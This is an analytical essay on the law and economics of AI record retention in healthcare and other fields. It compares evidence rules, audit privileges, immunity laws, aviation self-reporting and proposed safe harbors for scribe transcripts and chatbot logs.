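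Much of this paperwork concerns the hospital's procedures rather than what the AI did for a particular patient. A hospital could have a thick file of committee minutes but no transcripts. Foley accepts that short retention periods can reduce storage and review costs, as long as the hospital meets its other record-keeping duties and includes the audio in any litigation hold.

A record of human review can hurt the defendant. A log showing that a doctor spent three minutes on a draft and corrected two errors is good evidence of care, but one showing that the doctor signed a 600-word note four seconds after opening it helps the patient's case. Hospitals that know their doctors rush will therefore be less keen to keep precise timestamps than hospitals whose doctors read their notes.

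A hospital may also need logs to recover money from a vendor. Suppose it settles a patient's claim for $1,000,000 and believes that a fault in the vendor's dosing software caused 60% of the harm. If it has an 80% chance of proving this with the logs and 20% without them, it can expect to recover $480,000 with them and $120,000 without. The logs are therefore worth $360,000 to the hospital, unless they show that a nurse entered the wrong weight.

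The vendor may want the same logs kept for its own defense, and the hospital may be the only one that has them. Reed Smith advises companies to make sure their contracts give them access to information they might need to defend a product liability claim. If vendors follow this advice, some hospitals' software contracts will require them to keep records that their own lawyers would rather delete.

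Insurers could also encourage people to keep records. The consultant in the earlier example had a reason to delete prompts because the policy excluded AI. If the policy instead covered AI errors only when a person had reviewed the output, the consultant would need a record of that review to get a claim paid. The wording of the exclusion could therefore affect record-keeping as much as the size of the premium does.

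An AI log that clears someone tends to end the dispute before any court writes an opinion, so it is hard to judge how often this happens. When a transcript contradicts a doctor, the case is more likely to continue and to appear in a law firm's newsletter. Lawyers who learn about AI records from published decisions will therefore see a disproportionate number of damaging ones.

### Logs that never existed

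All these rules work best on a record that somebody made and was supposed to keep. They differ in how they treat records that an organization deleted on schedule or never created:

| Rule | Deleted on schedule before any dispute | Never logged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 37(e) | Usually no penalty | No penalty, because nothing was lost |
| Product Liability Directive | Probably no failure to disclose, but the defendant has less to rebut with | Presumption of defect if the law required a logging function; otherwise only if a defect is likely and too hard to prove |
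| AI Act, from December 2027 | Usually lawful after six months | Unlawful for high-risk systems, lawful for most others |
| US securities rules | Unlawful before the retention period ends | Unlawful if the firm had to keep that communication |

American courts can sometimes order a party to start recording. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a search engine that people used to find pirated films. The site didn't log its users' requests, which stayed in a server's memory for only a few hours. A federal magistrate judge in California held that even this counted as stored information and ordered the site to save it from then on, but she didn't punish it for the data it had already let go. (The studios later won by default because the site's operators had deliberately destroyed other evidence.)

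Chatbot prompts pass through a server's memory too, so a judge could presumably make a company turn off zero data retention during a lawsuit. That would preserve future conversations but wouldn't recover the one that hurt someone.

These duties are harder to apply to shadow AI because they mostly depend on control of the records. Rule 37(e) may not apply to information outside a party's control, the Product Liability Directive covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the AI Act covers logs under the organization's control. If a nurse asks a personal chatbot account about a patient's dose, the hospital may not know that the chat exists, let alone be able to save it. Mondaq advises companies to identify where their AI chats are stored, including browser histories and vendors' websites, so that they can preserve the chats when necessary.

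A hospital that follows this advice may find dozens of personal accounts. If a lawsuit is already foreseeable, the hospital will have more trouble explaining any failure to ask the nurses to save their chats. A hospital that never asked about the accounts could say it didn't know about them. A judge might decide that it should have known, but the chats could be gone by then.

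## Does legal protection for records lead organizations to keep more of them?

Penalties for missing records mostly affect organizations that had a duty to keep them. Lawmakers can also reduce the legal risk of keeping records, either by keeping them out of court or by waiving penalties for people who report their own mistakes. Several industries have had such protections for decades, and researchers have compared places with and without some of them.

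### Environmental audits

An environmental audit is a company's own check on whether it is obeying pollution law. In the 1990s, lawmakers in many American states worried that companies avoided these audits because regulators or plaintiffs could use the results against them. Some states passed privilege laws, which keep an audit report out of legal proceedings, and some passed immunity laws, which waive penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and fixes. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counted 24 states with privilege laws, 22 with immunity laws and 20 with both.

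The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories to see whether these laws had worked. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, give the results for states with an audit law, states where an agency had only adopted a policy of leniency, and states with neither:

| Share of factories | Audit law | Policy only | Neither |
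|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing grew by four percentage points in states with an audit law and by seven in states without one, so the laws had no visible effect. Stoner and Miller worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which paid for the survey and had long opposed such laws, but the EPA did not write the questions or conduct the interviews. A bigger limitation is that the survey covered factories with major pollution permits, and about three-quarters of them were already auditing, so it is weak evidence about small firms that had never audited. It also asked about any past disclosure, which would include disclosures made before the laws.

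The laws don't seem to have reassured the factories that did not audit. In states with an audit law, 47% of these factories said concern about regulators getting the report was a very important reason for not auditing, compared with 36% in states with only a policy. The difference could be due to chance, because only about 200 factories in the whole survey did not audit. The laws may have failed to reassure them because a state privilege doesn't bind the EPA, which can bring its own cases in federal court.

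Inspections may matter more than privilege. In 1996 the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering lower penalties for violations they disclosed and announcing inspections for the following year. Twelve mills disclosed violations. The offer and the threat came in the same letter, though, so we can't tell which one led the mills to disclose.

*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) studied a much larger group, about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste. Only 325 of them disclosed a violation to the EPA in 2001. A typical facility had about a 0.02% chance of doing so, and a state immunity law roughly doubled that chance. Privilege laws made no detectable difference, probably because privilege doesn't reward a company for disclosing anything. Privilege might still have led companies to audit more and fix the violations they found without telling anyone, which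 Stafford's data would not show. Among the 35,000 largest producers of waste, the estimated effect of immunity was nearly as big but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

More disclosures may not improve oversight. Stafford found that disclosing a violation cut a facility's chance of an inspection the next year by about four-fifths on average. A company could therefore report a paperwork error to keep inspectors from finding a more serious violation. An earlier study that Stafford cites found that over 90% of disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping.

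The evidence on whether privilege reduces pollution is mixed. Khanna and Diah (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, found no significant effect of privilege or immunity laws on auditing by large companies. Facilities that audited were more likely to comply with the Clean Air Act, but privilege laws were associated with worse compliance. Guerrero and Innes followed 93 industries across the country from 1989 to 2003 and linked privilege to 15.7% lower toxic emissions and complete immunity to 11.7% higher emissions. The effects were at most about half as large in models that accounted for the previous year's emissions. They think privilege encourages audits and that complete immunity leaves companies with too little reason to prevent violations.

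But Guerrero and Innes did not measure auditing, so their explanation is a guess. Most states with either law had both, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A state with both would have emissions about 4% lower on these estimates. None of these studies isolates the effect of legal uncertainty, because the laws both changed the consequences of an audit and made them clearer.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

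Before 1968, many American pilots and air traffic controllers did not report near collisions because they feared punishment, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). The FAA, which regulates aviation, responded by promising not to punish anyone involved in a reported near collision. This policy lasted through 1971, and the FAA started a broader program in 1975. Since 1976, the reports have gone to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, can't take away a pilot's license.

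According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, if a pilot accidentally descends below the assigned altitude and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find a violation but will waive any fine or license suspension. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots who lack the necessary competence. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

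NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. The waiver can't explain this growth by itself, because it was there from the start. Electronic reporting has made reports easier to submit, and their number depends on how much people fly. The annual total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Still, it seems unlikely that people would have sent NASA more than two million reports if they expected to lose their licenses for it.

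The reports have practical uses. After one of them, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that warns pilots away from a stretch of pavement. But NASA removes names and destroys the original reports after coding them, so outsiders can't check its analysts' work. Protection can also keep information from regulators. At one stage, the FAA did not let its own inspectors use confidential data from airlines' voluntary safety programs to oversee those airlines.

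### Medical errors in the United States and Denmark

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organizations, which study errors from many hospitals. The analyses are privileged in state and federal courts, but patients' charts and other original records are not. A hospital could use this protection for a report on its AI scribe's errors, but the scribe's transcripts would probably remain open to discovery because they are original records of visits.

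The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization and that nearly all of them found it valuable. These figures don't show that the hospitals analyzed more errors than before. Many states already had privileges for peer review, and a federal insurance rule gave larger hospitals a separate reason to join.

Hospitals also can't always be sure which reports the 2005 law covers, though it was meant to make them feel safe writing reports. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the law to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep.

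Denmark went further in 2004 by requiring hospital staff to report medical errors and barring employers, health authorities and courts from punishing people for what they reported. Staff filed several thousand reports in the first year. A decade later the annual number was well over 100,000, though by then the system also covered family doctors, care homes, patients and relatives.

Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so we can't tell from the increase what protection alone would have achieved. Danish patients also depend less on these reports than American patients would, because a public scheme compensates many injuries without proof of negligence. Keeping a report from a patient's lawyer therefore does less harm in Denmark.

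### Lenders who test themselves

American credit law has a narrower protection. A bank can check whether its staff discriminate by sending in two testers with similar finances but different races and comparing what the staff tell them. Since 1996, federal law has kept the results of such self-tests from regulators and loan applicants who might use them against the bank.

The protection applies only if the test produces information that the bank couldn't get from its existing loan files and the bank corrects any likely violation it finds. The bank can't keep the results secret and also cite them in its own defense. It must also keep the records for 25 months, and the protection doesn't cover the fact that it ran a test or the method it used.

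These conditions would work well for AI because they would let an organization test a model privately without letting it hide how the model treated real people. Suppose a bank gives its credit model 1,000 pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the applicants' names. The results are new information, so they would probably be protected. If the bank instead analyzes how the model treated last year's real applicants, the results come from its loan files and get no protection.

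But the second analysis is often more useful, and the law doesn't make it safer. It is also unclear how many more tests banks run because of the privilege. Bank examiners could find out, since they are allowed to ask whether a test took place even when they can't see the result.

### Protecting scribe transcripts

Goodman and Morgan propose several ways to make AI scribe transcripts safer for hospitals to keep. According to IPCSG's summary of their article, existing law may already protect transcripts that a hospital uses strictly for quality improvement, such as checking the scribe's accuracy. They also want new protections for transcripts linked to patients. These could be safe harbors or "blackout" periods during which nobody could obtain the transcripts for a malpractice case.

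The effect of a blackout would depend heavily on its length. If patients have two years to sue, a three-year blackout would keep transcripts out of most malpractice cases, while a one-year blackout would mainly lead hospitals to delete them later. Even the shorter blackout would help an auditor, who could study a year of visits instead of two weeks, but it would still be too short for the research on rare cancers.

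Misrai and colleagues are more concerned with doctors' fear of their employers. They propose a firewall that separates disciplinary decisions from audits meant to help doctors improve. A committee independent of the doctor's managers would run the audit, and the doctor could contest a finding before it went on record. The hospital could use audit findings for discipline only with due process, and the consent forms would have to explain when it might do so. If the transcript didn't show why a doctor chose a treatment, the auditor could record "insufficient information" instead of a failure.

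A hospital's promise of a firewall might make doctors more willing to accept recordings, but it can't stop a court from ordering the hospital to hand over an audit. It would therefore do little to reassure a hospital lawyer who wants to delete transcripts because of malpractice suits. Misrai and colleagues want hospitals to clarify the local rules on discovery before they start recording.

### Safe harbors for AI companies

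The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers rather than doctors or hospitals. If a doctor used an AI to provide care and it made an error, the patient could not sue the developer, as long as the developer had published certain documents about how the model works and where it fails. As introduced, the bill requires developers to update these documents within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure, and it doesn't protect reckless behavior. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

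The bill would give developers a reason to publish failures they know about, which might otherwise become evidence against them. It would give them less reason to look for unknown ones. It could also make hospitals more cautious about their transcripts if they expected to pay more in damages. In the earlier example, the vendor was responsible for half of a $1,000,000 award. If the vendor were immune, either the patient would lose that $500,000 or the doctor and hospital might have to pay more.

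Some states already have narrower protections. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make its AI misbehave. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defense doesn't apply when an injured customer sues under ordinary negligence law. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots offers a defense to companies that file a safety policy with the state and keep documents on their training data and safety work. These documents could help an auditor understand the product, but they don't record what the chatbot told a particular patient.

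### Protecting the analysis but not the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues suggest protecting investigators' reports on cyberattacks from use in civil lawsuits, whether or not a lawyer hired the investigators, and requiring the company to disclose specified facts about the attack.

Protecting reports and requiring disclosure would each work badly alone. With only the protection, a company could learn how hackers got in while its customers and insurers learned nothing. A disclosure requirement by itself would give the company another reason not to investigate. Under both rules, the company could accept a list of recommendations without having to give it to future plaintiffs, but it would still have to disclose that the hackers had used a server it hadn't updated.

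A similar rule for AI scribes could protect a hospital's discussion of why an error happened but require it to disclose which version of the software it used, which notes were wrong and when it learned of the errors. The hard part would be separating facts from analysis. If a hospital checks a sample of notes and finds serious errors in 4% of them, that rate is a fact that exists only because of the hospital's analysis. Protecting the rate would keep useful evidence from patients, but requiring hospitals to disclose it would give them a reason not to calculate it. Lawmakers could avoid that disincentive by requiring every hospital to check a sample.

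### What protection costs injured people

Environmental groups called some audit protections a free pass for polluters, and injured patients could make a similar complaint about privileged transcripts. How much the privilege harms those patients depends on whether hospitals would have kept the transcripts without it.

In the earlier example, keeping logs reduced a hospital's chance of a claim from 2% to 1.6% but raised its chance of losing from 30% to 40%. If a privilege kept the logs out of court, the chance of losing would stay at 30% and the hospital's expected cost would be $4,800 a year, less than the $6,000 it would pay without logs. It would therefore keep them, and fewer patients would get hurt. But the privilege would also reduce the expected cost for a hospital that already kept its logs, from $6,400 to $4,800. Its patients would be no safer, and those it injured would receive $1,600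 a year less on average.

Suppose 80 of 100 hospitals already keep logs and another ten start because of the privilege. If each prevented claim represents $1,000,000 of harm, the privilege prevents $40,000 of harm a year at those ten hospitals (10 × 0.4% × $1,000,000). Injured patients at the 80 that already kept logs lose $128,000 in compensation. If only five hospitals had already kept logs, their patients would lose $8,000. Privilege therefore makes more sense for scribe transcripts, which most hospitals reportedly delete, than it did for environmental audits, which most large factories were already doing.

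The calculation leaves out deterrence. A hospital that pays less for its mistakes has less reason to make doctors proofread. Guerrero and Innes suspected that this effect explained the higher emissions in states with complete immunity. The calculation also assumes that the privilege covers only the logs. A hospital could label every transcript "quality improvement", much as Google's employees copied lawyers on emails. The credit rule limits this problem by excluding anything the bank could get from its normal files.

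### Matching the remedy to the behavior

Most of these remedies would do more about missing records than about hidden AI use or unapproved tools:

| Remedy | Concealment | Shadow AI | Thin records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep transcripts out of court | Little effect | Little effect | Strongest effect, if protection lasts long enough |
| Firewall between audit and discipline | Some help, if it covers staff who admit using AI | Some help, if it covers unapproved tools | Helps where staff object to recording, not where lawyers do |
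| Waive penalties for prompt self-reports | Strongest effect | Reveals use but may not reduce it | Adds reports, but not logs |
| Clearer professional guidance | Helps if it permits open use | Helps if employers then approve better tools | Could increase or reduce them |
| Safe harbor for developers | Little effect | Little effect | More documents about the product, but not about its use |
| Protect analysis and require facts | Little effect | Little effect | Helps with both missing reports and missing facts |

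A hospital could adopt a version of the aviation waiver without a new law. It could promise not to discipline a nurse who reports within ten days that a personal chatbot gave her the wrong dose, unless she acted recklessly. The hospital would learn about a tool it didn't know its staff were using. The promise wouldn't bind a licensing board or a patient's lawyer, but most workers seem to fear their employers more than the courts.

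Of the remedies, clearer guidance addresses uncertainty most directly. The Nuffield Trust wants British policymakers and regulators to clarify professional liability immediately and issue national guidance covering administrative and clinical tools. In the meantime, it advises practices to encourage open discussion of all AI use and agree on which tools are acceptable and how to report harm. England's September 2026 guidance on liability and indemnity meets part of the Trust's request to policymakers and regulators.

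The effect would depend on the rule the guidance set. A rule that doctors take enough care if they check the draft against their memory of the visit before signing would be clear and fairly reassuring. A rule that doctors are personally liable for every error made by an unapproved tool would be just as clear, but a doctor who had already used one would have more reason to hide that. Even the first rule might not lead a hospital to keep the transcripts, since it would need only proof that its doctors had checked their drafts.
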